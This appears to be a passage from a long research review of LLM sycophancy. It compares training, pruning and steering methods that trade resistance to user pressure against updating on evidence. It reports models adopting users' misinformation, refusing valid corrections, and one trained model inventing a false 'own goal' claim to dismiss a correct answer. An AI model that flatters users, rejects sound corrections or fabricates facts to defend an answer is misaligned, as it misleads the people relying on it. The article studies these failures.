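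| Training | Misinformation adopted | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct before and after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 73.1% → 40.1% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 65.2% → 55.7% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.9% → 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.2% → 73.4% |

After resist-only training, the model gave the correct answer only 13.7% of the time when the other speaker was right, down from 61.5% before training. Resist-only training scored best on the misinformation test, but balanced training scored only slightly lower there and did better than the original model in both halves of the trivia test.

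In one conversation, the resist-only model had answered that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, when Martin Peters scored too. The other model cited the official match report and Peters's goal in the 78th minute. The resist-only model then falsely claimed that this was an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller. A chatbot could invent a fact in the same way to dismiss a true news report.

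The 13.7% figure probably overstates how much the model came to resist correct information. Its accuracy before any challenge fell from 73.1% to 43.9% because resist-only training made it stop answering questions in some runs. This may also make its misinformation score look better than it should, since a model can't adopt misinformation if it doesn't answer.

The evidence from Mistral-7B is clearer. Resist-only training raised its accuracy after wrong suggestions from 25.3% to 64.7%, which shows it was still answering questions, but lowered its accuracy after right suggestions from 65.6% to 22.4%. The model accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones, so its average accuracy across the two cases changed little, from 45.4% to 43.6%. Balanced training raised the average to 56.1%, although accuracy after right suggestions fell from the original 65.6% to 59.2%.

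### What the balanced model goes by

A model that resists wrong suggestions and accepts right ones must have some way of telling them apart. To find it, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B will switch to the other speaker's answer. Its six inputs were how much the original model's answers vary across 20 attempts at the question, the probabilities the trained model assigns to its own answer and to the alternative, how confident each side sounds, and whether the alternative is correct.

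The regression predicted 96.4% of the decisions with all the features, and 95.9% with only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. None of the other features had a significant effect. The balanced model switches when it assigns a high probability to the alternative and a low one to its own answer, however confident either side sounds. This works for trivia because the right answer usually appears somewhere in the training data, and a model can often recognise an answer it failed to produce.

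The same rule would fail for surprising news. Suppose a user tells a model with a 2025 cutoff that Maduro is in American custody. The model's training data places him in Caracas as president, so it would assign a high probability to its old answer and a very low one to the user's. It would then keep the old answer, as its balanced training had taught it to. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model would use its prior but leave out the likelihood ratio of the new evidence.

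The regression had no feature for the quality of the evidence, so it does not show that the model would ignore a newspaper article. The training conversations also contained little evidence to assess, because two small models were arguing from memory and sometimes made up their support. The balanced model learned to compare answers but got hardly any practice weighing a source against its own expectations.

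*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of training on multiple-choice questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. Some questions tested academic and professional knowledge, and others asked for the safe response to a harmful or sensitive situation. After the model answered, it received three rounds of messages persuading it towards a wrong answer if it had been right, or towards the right answer if it had been wrong. Every message began by claiming that the new answer was "actually" the correct one. Most then added an argument written by another language model, such as an appeal to data, authority or emotion.

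The signal detection measures from the first section can be applied to these results if a wrong challenge is treated as a false claim and a correct challenge as a true one. The table gives the rates after the third round and the d′ and c calculated from them.

| Questions and training | Wrong challenges resisted | Right corrections refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, none | 3.4% | 1.3% | 0.41 | +2.03 |
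| Knowledge, resist-only | 93.4% | 85.7% | 0.44 | −1.29 |
| Knowledge, balanced | 26.5% | 10.6% | 0.62 | +0.94 |
| Safety, none | 5.8% | 28.4% | −1.00 | +1.07 |
| Safety, resist-only | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.22 | −2.36 |
| Safety, balanced | 86.0% | 29.7% | 1.62 | −0.27 |

On knowledge questions, resist-only training took the model from accepting nearly all challenges to rejecting nearly all of them, but barely changed its discernment, or ability to tell correct challenges from misleading ones. After balanced training, the model remained open to correction, but it still accepted 73.5% of the misleading appeals, and its discernment rose only slightly. Balanced training worked far better on safety questions, where the model resisted most wrong challenges and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

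The comparison is a little rough because the two rates come from different questions. A model is given misleading appeals only on questions it first answered correctly. The resist-only model's refusal rate on safety questions is also less certain because it began with only about 47 wrong answers to them.

The gap between the safety and knowledge questions probably comes from differences in the model's existing knowledge. The appeals for right and wrong answers had the same form, so the model had to use its own knowledge to tell them apart. Before any persuasion, it answered 72% of the safety questions correctly but only 37% of the knowledge questions. A model can also answer many safety questions without special knowledge if it generally prefers the harmless option. If balanced training mainly helps a model use the knowledge it has, it should help least with events after the training cutoff.

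### A hesitant user with the right answer

An older method shows how a gap of this kind can enter the training data. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted to teach models that the truth of a claim does not depend on the user's opinion of it. They turned examples from 17 public datasets into true and false statements, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. To each statement they added a user who agreed or disagreed with it. Their template presents the user as a professor of linguistics and the claim as one about linguistics, yet the correct response ignores the professor's view.

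Before training, the researchers removed every claim that the model misjudged when no user gave an opinion. They reasoned that a model can't learn to separate truth from opinion using claims it misjudges, and might instead learn to agree or disagree at random. After training on the filtered data, the larger models stopped agreeing with users who endorsed sums like 1 + 1 = 956446. The 62-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-PaLM behaved erratically when trained without the filter.

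But the filter also removed every case in which the user had information that the model lacked. A model trained on the remaining cases learns that other people's opinions, even experts', carry no information. This is harmless when the model already has the answer, but the user may be its only source on events after its training cutoff.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested how often models accept a correction from a user who is right. In 1,000 cases where a model had first answered a question wrongly, they added the message "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure". They compared four methods on three small models. The methods included fine-tuning on the kind of data that Wei and colleagues had introduced; chain-of-thought prompting, which only asks the model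 to think step by step; and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct final answers.

The fourth was their own method, SMART, which also uses reinforcement learning but rewards reasoning as well as answers. The model explores many lines of reasoning for each question and branches more widely where it is uncertain how to continue. Each step t earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer:

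reward(t) = H(answer | steps up to t − 1) − H(answer | steps up to t)

H is entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probability spreads over possible answers. A correct final answer earns a further reward.

The table shows how often models accepted the hesitant user's correct answer under each method. Its last column gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in a different test, where the user's message contained a false claim.

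| Method | Accepted, LLaMA2-7B | Accepted, Mistral-7B | Accepted, Qwen2.5-7B | Correct despite a false claim, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% | 21.6% |
| GRPO | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% | 50.3% |

The fine-tuned models accepted the fewest corrections. Beigi and colleagues do not report acceptance rates for the untrained models without a special prompt, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning reduced acceptance. The closest available comparison is with chain-of-thought prompting, which does not change the model's weights. The fine-tuned models' acceptance rates were 27 to 40 percentage points lower than those of the prompted models, although the prompt itself may have made models more agreeable.

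A model with good grounds for its first answer might also reasonably reject these corrections, since the user gives no reason and admits to being unsure. The acceptance rate therefore measures openness to a hint more than warranted updating, and a high rate can come from credulity. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 73.3% of correct hints but answered only 7.5% of questions correctly when the user supplied a falsehood. SMART did best on both tests for this model, a result that neither general trust nor general suspicion could produce.

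SMART's success would be hard to repeat for recent events, because reasoning cannot recover what the training data never contained. SMART also rewards each reasoning step that reduces the model's uncertainty, even if the step makes the model surer of a wrong answer. During training, the reward for correct final answers counteracts this. A deployed model reasoning about today's news gets no such correction, and several confident steps could lead it from "I have no record of this" to "this did not happen".

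### Pressure without evidence, evidence without pressure

A prompt can state the difference between insistence and evidence directly. One used in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tells the model not to change its answer "merely because the user pushes back". Training, however, has to convey the difference through examples. To test whether it does, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured responses to insistence and to evidence separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*.

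Each test has two turns. The model first answers a question. If its answer is right, the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" If its answer is wrong, it receives a short passage that supports the right one. This gives two rates:

unsupported yielding = right answers that become wrong after pressure ÷ all right first answers

warranted updating = wrong answers that become right after evidence ÷ all wrong first answers

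A good model has a low first rate and a high second rate. Ma and colleagues presented the same evidence in two ways, either beginning the message with "Here is a reference note" or putting "I think" before the passage, as though it were the user's own claim.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four datasets. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, PopQA asks about obscure people and things, and AQuA contains math word problems. In EX-FEVER, the model judges whether a factual claim is true or false. The evidence came from Wikipedia or from explanations supplied with the datasets.

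Before any further training, the two Llama models gave up more than 70% of their right answers under pressure, averaged over the datasets. Gemma gave up 49.9% and Qwen 17.1%. When given a reference note, the four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers.

The same passage worked less well when presented as the user's own claim. Average updating fell from 60.7% to 53.9% for Llama-3.1, from 64.1% to 55.6% for Llama-3.2, from 59.8% to 44.7% for Gemma and from 53.7% to 40.0% for Qwen. The largest drop was Qwen's on EX-FEVER, from 81.2% to 45.6%, though on TruthfulQA the user's version did slightly better for all four models. Giving a user's statement less weight may be reasonable, since the model has no access to its source. But "I think" also expresses doubt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from distrust of users. The overall drop is still a concern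 for news, because users often type or paste the evidence into a chatbot themselves.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO in three ways. Anti-pressure training, a form of resist-only training, favoured keeping a right answer under pressure. Updating training favoured correcting a wrong answer after evidence, and joint training combined both sets of examples. The table shows some of the changes on new questions, in percentage points. The aim is for yielding to fall and updating to rise.

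| Model and dataset | Training | Unsupported yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, EX-FEVER | Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, EX-FEVER | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | Anti-pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | Updating | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
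| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | Joint | +17.5 | +6.9 | +13.2 |

The worst case is Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER. Anti-pressure training reduced unsupported yielding by 32.9 points but also reduced warranted updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. Before training, the model corrected about 80% of its errors after a reference note on the questions set aside for building the training data. If it started at a similar level on the new questions, the trained model corrected only about a quarter of its errors on them. EX-FEVER is also the dataset closest to fact-checking, since the model must decide whether a claim is true and then reconsider after reading a written explanation. However, its claims come from encyclopedia articles, and few are surprising.

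Anti-pressure training reduced yielding to pressure in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, at least one of the two updating rates also fell, though some of these falls were only one to three points. The other four combinations all involved Qwen, which had resisted pressure best before the training and resisted it less well afterwards.

Anti-pressure training does not always cause this damage. On PopQA, it improved Llama-3.1 on every measure when used alone, and joint training improved the model further. Joint training also repaired the worst case, which was on EX-FEVER. A few hundred examples of good evidence reversed a loss of about 50 points there, leaving updating slightly better than before and keeping most of the added resistance.

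Even so, joint training worsened at least one measure while improving another in seven of the 16 combinations. The failures differed greatly in size. Gemma failed only once, losing half a point in updating on EX-FEVER, while Llama-3.2 lost 24.3 points with reference notes on the same dataset. Llama-3.1's failure on AQuA may come from an uneven mixture. Its joint training set had 875 updating examples and only 336 anti-pressure ones, and yielding rose almost as much as after updating training alone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had used equal numbers of each. The same imbalance can't explain Qwen's failures, because its set had more anti-pressure examples than updating ones.

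The trade-off also appeared when Ma and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better replies. Updating got worse in nine of the 13 combinations where resistance improved, and joint training had mixed results in six of 16. For Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, however, updating fell by only about 10 points, compared with about 50 under DPO, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the training method. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the measured trade-off also depends on how much a model may write before it answers.

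For news, the main limitation of these tests is that the evidence is always correct, so a model that believed every note would have a perfect updating rate. Pressure and evidence are also worded quite differently, so a model could learn to resist "Are you sure?" and accept "Here is a reference note" without judging what the note contains. The joint-trained Llama-3.1 has learned to tell an objection from a document, which is useful when a user pastes in a genuine report. But hoaxes come with articles too, so a chatbot also has to tell genuine reports from fabricated ones.

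### Do yielding and updating use the same parts of the model?

Ma and colleagues suspected that the trade-off arises because a model uses the same internal machinery to give in to pressure and to learn from evidence. To find the components involved, they looked at individual neurons and attention heads and estimated how much each one's reaction to the user's second message changes this quantity:

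m = log [probability of the right answer ÷ probability of a chosen wrong answer]

They ranked the components by this estimate, once for pressure and once for evidence. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons appeared in both rankings, depending on the model, as did 26 to 35 of the top 50 attention heads. Across all four datasets, the two lists of top 50 neurons overlapped by 38% to 90%, while two random lists would overlap by less than 0.03%.

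The components on each list affect the answers. When the researchers copied the activity of the top 5,000 components from a run with a second message into a run without one, they reproduced 63% to 85% of the shift that the message caused on PopQA. Copying randomly chosen components had almost no effect.

They also compared the directions in which the two kinds of message push a model's internal activations. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For each combination of model and dataset, the average cosine was between 0.40 and 0.84.

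This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. Both directions measure the difference between conversations with and without a second message. Any second message, even "Thank you", would probably push the activations partly in the same direction, and many of the shared neurons may handle follow-up messages or the naming of a new answer. Comparing with a neutral message would separate these possibilities, but the study compared with random components. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their copying test shows that the components are involved in each behaviour separately and does not establish a common mechanism.

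If the two behaviours do overlap, removing the overlap might allow a developer to change one without the other. Ma and colleagues tried this with steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. From the yielding direction v_y they subtracted the part that lies along the updating direction v_u, and they did the same in reverse:

v_y⊥ = v_y − (projection of v_y onto v_u)

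v_u⊥ = v_u − (projection of v_u onto v_y)

In orthogonalized steering, each new direction is at right angles to the other behaviour's original direction. A setting counted as selective if yielding did not rise and both updating rates improved. Orthogonalizing raised the number of selective settings from five to ten out of 36.

The gains are small enough to be partly due to chance. The steering test used 120 TruthfulQA questions, split into two smaller groups according to each model's first answers. For Llama-3.1, the best setting cut yielding by 9.4 points (five questions) and raised the two updating rates by 4.5 points (three questions) and 1.5 points (one question). Qwen's only selective setting left yielding unchanged and produced one more correction under each form of evidence. Gemma's best result came from ordinary steering without the subtraction. These results suggest only that separate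 control may be possible.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a similar problem with a simpler kind of steering. He computed the difference between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations when it was about to disagree with a user and when it was about to agree, and added that difference while the model ran. He then presented the model with both sides of 25 topics, such as one user who thought cats were better than dogs and another who thought the opposite. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly everyone on matters of taste, and steering cut its agreement with the two sides by 92% and 75%. But steering also cut agreement by 20% on a set of plainly true statements, which included that astronauts landed on the Moon, that vaccines do not cause autism and that the Earth is round.

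Sycophancy tests usually present only the false side of such topics. The model hardly ever agreed with that side to begin with, so these tests would have missed this loss. Buchan also found that the model internally represents deferential agreement and factual agreement in largely different ways, yet the steering direction affected both. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-machinery explanation, because a model may distinguish the two kinds of agreement even when a developer's method does not make use of the difference.

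Steering reduced the model's agreement more when the model had sided less firmly with one position. It removed most of the agreement on topics where the model would agree with either side, such as cats versus dogs, and much less on settled facts, such as the Earth being round. The correlation was 0.88 across the original topics and 0.84 across 12 new ones. A model has no settled position on an event after its training cutoff, so steering might also remove most of its agreement with a true report of that event, even if the model still agrees with settled facts.

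## Are the models that resist users best also the hardest to correct?

In one comparison, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source instead, Opus adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. The model that resisted users better was also much harder to correct. If this held in general, the chatbot that scores best on sycophancy tests would also be the most likely to keep denying a real event after a user shows it the news.

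Itai Shapira, Myra Cheng and Hadas Orgad, who report the comparison in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think the two tendencies go together because they are largely the same tendency. Other experiments suggest a weaker link that depends on how a model answers and what it can check.

### Pleasing the user or believing the user

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings teaches a model to agree. Shapira and colleagues think this puts too much emphasis on the user. A language model constantly revises its answers in response to the text it is given, such as documents, search results and corrections, and they call this in-context updating. A user's opinion is more text of this kind. In their view, sycophancy on factual questions happens when the model gives that opinion more weight than it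 deserves, as a careless reader might believe a rumour without wanting to please anyone.

If approval were the main cause, it should matter a great deal who makes a claim and who will read the answer. If overweighting is the cause, claims from anyone should move the model, and better-supported claims should move it more. To test this, Shapira and colleagues gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They kept the questions a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had rated most plausible.

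They first varied the source of the sentence, presenting it as the user's own belief, a friend's opinion, a professor's statement, a textbook's answer or the output of a lookup tool. All of these drew models towards the wrong answer, and credible sources did so far more often than the user. The user still had more influence than a friend or stranger with no credentials, so being the user seems to matter in itself. Next they described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and models followed it more often when the stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

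The tool experiment is the most encouraging one for news. A user's claim that a tool had returned an answer swayed most models nearly as much as an answer from the tool itself. A user who relays a newspaper's report might therefore have much of the newspaper's influence on a model. But Ma and colleagues found that smaller models discounted a passage introduced with "I think", so the wording probably matters.

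Finally, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. In both cases, they said the score depended only on correctness. The user's false belief had about the same effect either way. The models were not ignoring the information about who would see the answer, because they used it in a side task where the best choice depended on who would receive the response.

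This is good evidence against deliberate flattery, in which a model has the correct answer but gives the one the user wants to hear. It is weaker evidence against approval as the origin of the behaviour, because training on users' ratings could leave a model with a habit of agreeing regardless of who is watching. The explanation also covers only factual questions. An intervention that reduced factual sycophancy in two smaller models did not consistently reduce their overly positive feedback on users' poems and arguments. That feedback may well come from a wish for approval or something like it.

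### What separates Opus from Sonnet

On half of the questions used to compare Opus and Sonnet, the model had started with the right answer and then received a wrong suggestion. On the other half, it had started with a wrong answer and then received the right one. If the two halves count equally, Sonnet's 98% adoption rate means it adopted at least 96% of the wrong answers that credible sources endorsed, and Opus's 27% means it adopted at most 54% of the right ones.

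So Sonnet was open to correction, but it also readily believed almost anything attributed to a textbook or an expert. It followed credible sources 20 percentage points more often than users, compared with 6 points for Opus. On the z scale used for d′, the gaps are 1.28 for Sonnet and 0.19 for Opus. A model that cannot check a news event itself has to rely on distinguishing between speakers. Sonnet would probably accept corrections from news reports more readily than Opus, whether the reports were genuine or fake.

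The difference between the models might also reflect confidence, since a model that is surer of its first answer will change it less often, whoever objects. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and address it by comparing each model with itself. They added system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user, and they also tried steering on two smaller open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet models also became less willing to follow credible sources. The drop in how often models adopted the user's claims was closely correlated with the drop in how often they adopted those of credible sources, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones.

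A correlation shows how consistently two drops vary together, but not their relative size. Suppose three prompts cut deference to users by 10, 20 and 30 points and deference to good sources by 1, 2 and 3 points. The correlation would be perfect, yet most developers would accept that tradeoff. Some mitigations also did general damage. One prompt lowered Llama's trivia score from 62.4% to 37.2%, and steering lowered it to 21.6%. That damage, rather than a specific link between sycophancy and updating, may explain part of the shared decline in the open-weight models.

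Other evidence suggests that confidence in its answers does not fully explain Opus's firmness. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models to judge 240 moral vignettes, 21 times each, to measure how consistent each judgement was. They then replayed the conversations with and without a line of pushback. Across ten models, pushback changed answers about 37 to 40 percentage points more often on vignettes where a model's own judgements were clearly divided than on those where they were unanimous. Opus 5 was the exception, and pushback did not change its answers even where its judgements were divided. Moral judgements differ from factual ones, but a model that holds firm when it is unsure would be hard to correct about the news.

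Huang and Zhang also found that the type of pushback matters a great deal. Sonnet 5 moved by 25.5 points when a user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, but by only 4.0 points when the user hesitantly questioned the answer. The ten models' rankings under the two types of pushback were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01). Shapira and colleagues had the user name an answer, so they might have found a much smaller gap between Sonnet and Opus if the user had objected without naming one.

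Models that resist users better are not always harder to correct. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B yielded to unsupported pressure far less often than Llama-3.1-8B but updated on evidence nearly as often.

### What happens when a thousand weights are removed

Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared cause inside a model by removing some of the weights that support sycophancy and checking whether the model became worse at updating. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and removing one means setting it to zero. The method needs access to a model's weights, so the experiment used two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

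For each model, they collected 512 conversations in which it had given in to a user who offered no support, either by adopting the user's wrong answer or by dropping its own right answer when the user expressed doubt. They also collected 512 examples of behaviour they wanted to keep. Half were ordinary instructions and half were factual questions with no user opinion. Neither collection contained any claim from a credible source.

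They then estimated what removing each weight would do. Let ℓ be the model's loss on a response, which is higher when the model finds the response less likely. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

The derivative ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Removing the weight changes its value by −w, so multiplying the derivative by −w estimates the effect on the loss. A large positive average over the sycophantic conversations means that the model would be less likely to produce those responses without the weight. A large average effect in either direction on the other collection means that the weight matters for ordinary behaviour. Shapira and colleagues protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary behaviour, ranked the rest, and set the top 1,000 to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

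On new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, Llama gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. The models mostly kept their general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam, rose from 57.0% to 57.7%, although Qwen's fell from 67.9% to 64.3%.

The same removal also weakened the models' response to credible sources. The table shows how far a suggestion moved each model towards the suggested answer, measured as a change in natural log odds.

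| Suggestion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| User suggests the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source suggests a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The removal reduced both sycophancy and useful updating in both models, but in different proportions. For Llama this looks like a bad tradeoff, because the pull of a user's wrong answer fell by 35% while the pull of a reliable source's right answer fell by 53%. For Qwen the corresponding figures are 42% and 25%, so the removal reduced sycophancy more than useful updating.

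A change in log-odds is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so these numbers can also be read using Bayes' rule. Llama treated a reliable source's right answer as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 460 before the removal and about 17 afterwards. For an event with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, one such report would raise Llama's estimate to about 32% before the removal and to less than 2% afterwards.

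The lower figure is not obviously worse, though. A source that is right 90% of the time on four-option questions names a given option with probability 0.9 if that option is right and about 0.033 if it is wrong, a ratio of 27. By that standard, the original Llama was far too easily swayed by such sources, although a standard textbook would deserve more than 27. The more serious fault is that Llama hardly distinguished a reliable source from an unsupported user, either before the removal (6.14 against 5.91 for right answers) or after it (2.86 against 2.95). Removing the weights lowered its general level of trust but did not make it better at distinguishing the two.

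As a last check, Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only conversations in which the model had followed a credible source. The new set of 1,000 weights shared 30% of its members with the sycophancy set in Qwen and 39% in Llama, while a set chosen for recalling trivia shared about 1%. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples reproduced only 70% to 85% of the original set, so the overlap is a little under half of the maximum one could expect. This supports the idea that the two behaviours partly share a mechanism, but most of the weights are not shared, so a developer has some room to change one behaviour without the other.

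### More room to answer

Shapira and colleagues compared models on questions that all ended with an instruction to return only the letter of an option, which may matter a good deal. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee asked small models multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether they had been right or wrong, and let them write for a while before giving a final answer. He varied the limit on the reply between 96 and 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

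With the short limit, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With the long limit, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Both rates rose, but the correction rate rose much more. If keeping an answer counts as rejecting the objection, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Whether objections help overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Objections then cost the model ak of its answers and gain it (1 − a)c, so accuracy changes by

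Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when c > a(c + k), or in other words when a is below the break-even accuracy

a* = c/(c + k)

With short replies, the break-even accuracy a* is 0.123/(0.123 + 0.084), or 59.4%. Qwen3-4B was above that level, with 65.8% of its answers correct before the objections. Objections lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, though a drop that small could be due to chance. With long replies, a* is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76.1%. The model's initial accuracy of 66.0% was well below that level, and objections raised it by 5.7 points. The table shows more of Lee's results, including some on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

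| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76.1% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 62.6% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77.4% | +3.8 |
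| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | 85.5% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93.2% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74.2% | −1.2 |

The rule assumes users object to right and wrong answers equally often. Real users presumably object more often to wrong ones, so *a* should be the share of right answers among those users challenge. If half the challenged answers are right, the gain for Qwen3-4B on MMLU, calculated from the long-reply figures, is nearly 15 points.

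Lee also found signs that yielding and self-correction become distinct inside the model when it can reason at length. He trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-4B's internal activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then tested whether it also predicted which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies it did so better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.67 depending on the layer. With long replies the AUC was 0.41 to 0.49, no better than guessing. The classifier read the activations before the reply began, so the separation must have come from what the model did while writing.

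These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and Lee ran them in a compressed form, so the results may not hold for larger models. But Huang and Zhang saw something similar in a frontier model. They gave six models a short program to trace by hand and pushed back on both right and wrong answers. When a user mildly questioned its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers about 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It usually wrote out the calculation again, and when it did, it mostly reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when a user stated a contrary opinion, it abandoned right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would make both models look sycophantic.

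More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash reject more true assumptions when it was checking premises, so it does not improve every kind of judgement. It helps here because the model can work out the answer again, which it can't do for an event after its training cutoff. On a yes-or-no question about such an event, a model with no evidence either way would give in to an objection about as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Then c equals k, and objections help only if the model's accuracy is below the break-even point of 50%. To give in more often when it is wrong than when it is right, the model needs evidence about the event.

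### Steering away both behaviours at once

Steering failed to separate yielding from self-correction. Lee steered Qwen3-4B with the difference between its activations when it kept a right answer and when it abandoned one. At one steering strength, yielding fell from 6.1% to zero, but self-correction fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. He then tried steering only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when he used the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions. The obstacle is detecting when the model's first answer is wrong.

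Lee ran this test on Qwen3-4B without letting the model reason before it answered, because free replies took too long. That is the condition in which his classifier found yielding and self-correction linked. The result therefore does not show that steering would fail in the same way on a model allowed to reason.

In Buchan's experiment, steering made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less willing to agree even with true statements. At half strength, agreement fell to 33% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and to 78% on well-known facts. At full strength, the figures were 9% and 72%. The unintended drop in agreement with facts appeared early and grew slowly, while the intended drop on two-sided topics kept growing. Steering in a random direction did not produce a comparable pattern.

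He got his most striking result by changing only the prompt, without steering. When the original prompt asked the model to act as a friend in casual conversation, the model agreed with both sides of questions like cats versus dogs 93% of the time. When a neutral prompt asked whether it agreed with the statement, that rate fell to 5%, and the model still agreed with every true statement about settled facts. Adding half-strength steering to the neutral prompt lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

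The neutral prompt shows that a model's agreeableness and its acceptance of truth can change independently, even when its weights stay the same. But Llama had already learned the facts in question, such as the shape of the Earth, so this result may not extend to true claims that are new to the model.

### Telling right users from wrong ones

A direct test must measure how a model responds to both correct and incorrect users under the same pressure. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) did this with seven models in *Correction or Manipulation?*. They chose questions that a model consistently answered either rightly or wrongly, then had a user argue for a different answer in the same words each time. They computed how well each model told right users from wrong ones based on how often it gave way to each.

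GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro resisted best, giving way to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations under any kind of pressure. They also accepted fewer corrections than the other models, all of which gave way to right users at least 79% of the time. To that extent, the models that resist best are harder to correct. But the GPT-6 models were also by far the best at telling right users from wrong ones, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, while the DeepSeek and Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way to nearly everyone, right or wrong. For a model that gives way to 15% of wrong users, a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8 implies giving way to 68–78% of right ones. A stricter threshold for giving way makes a model reject more valid corrections, but better discernment limits how many.

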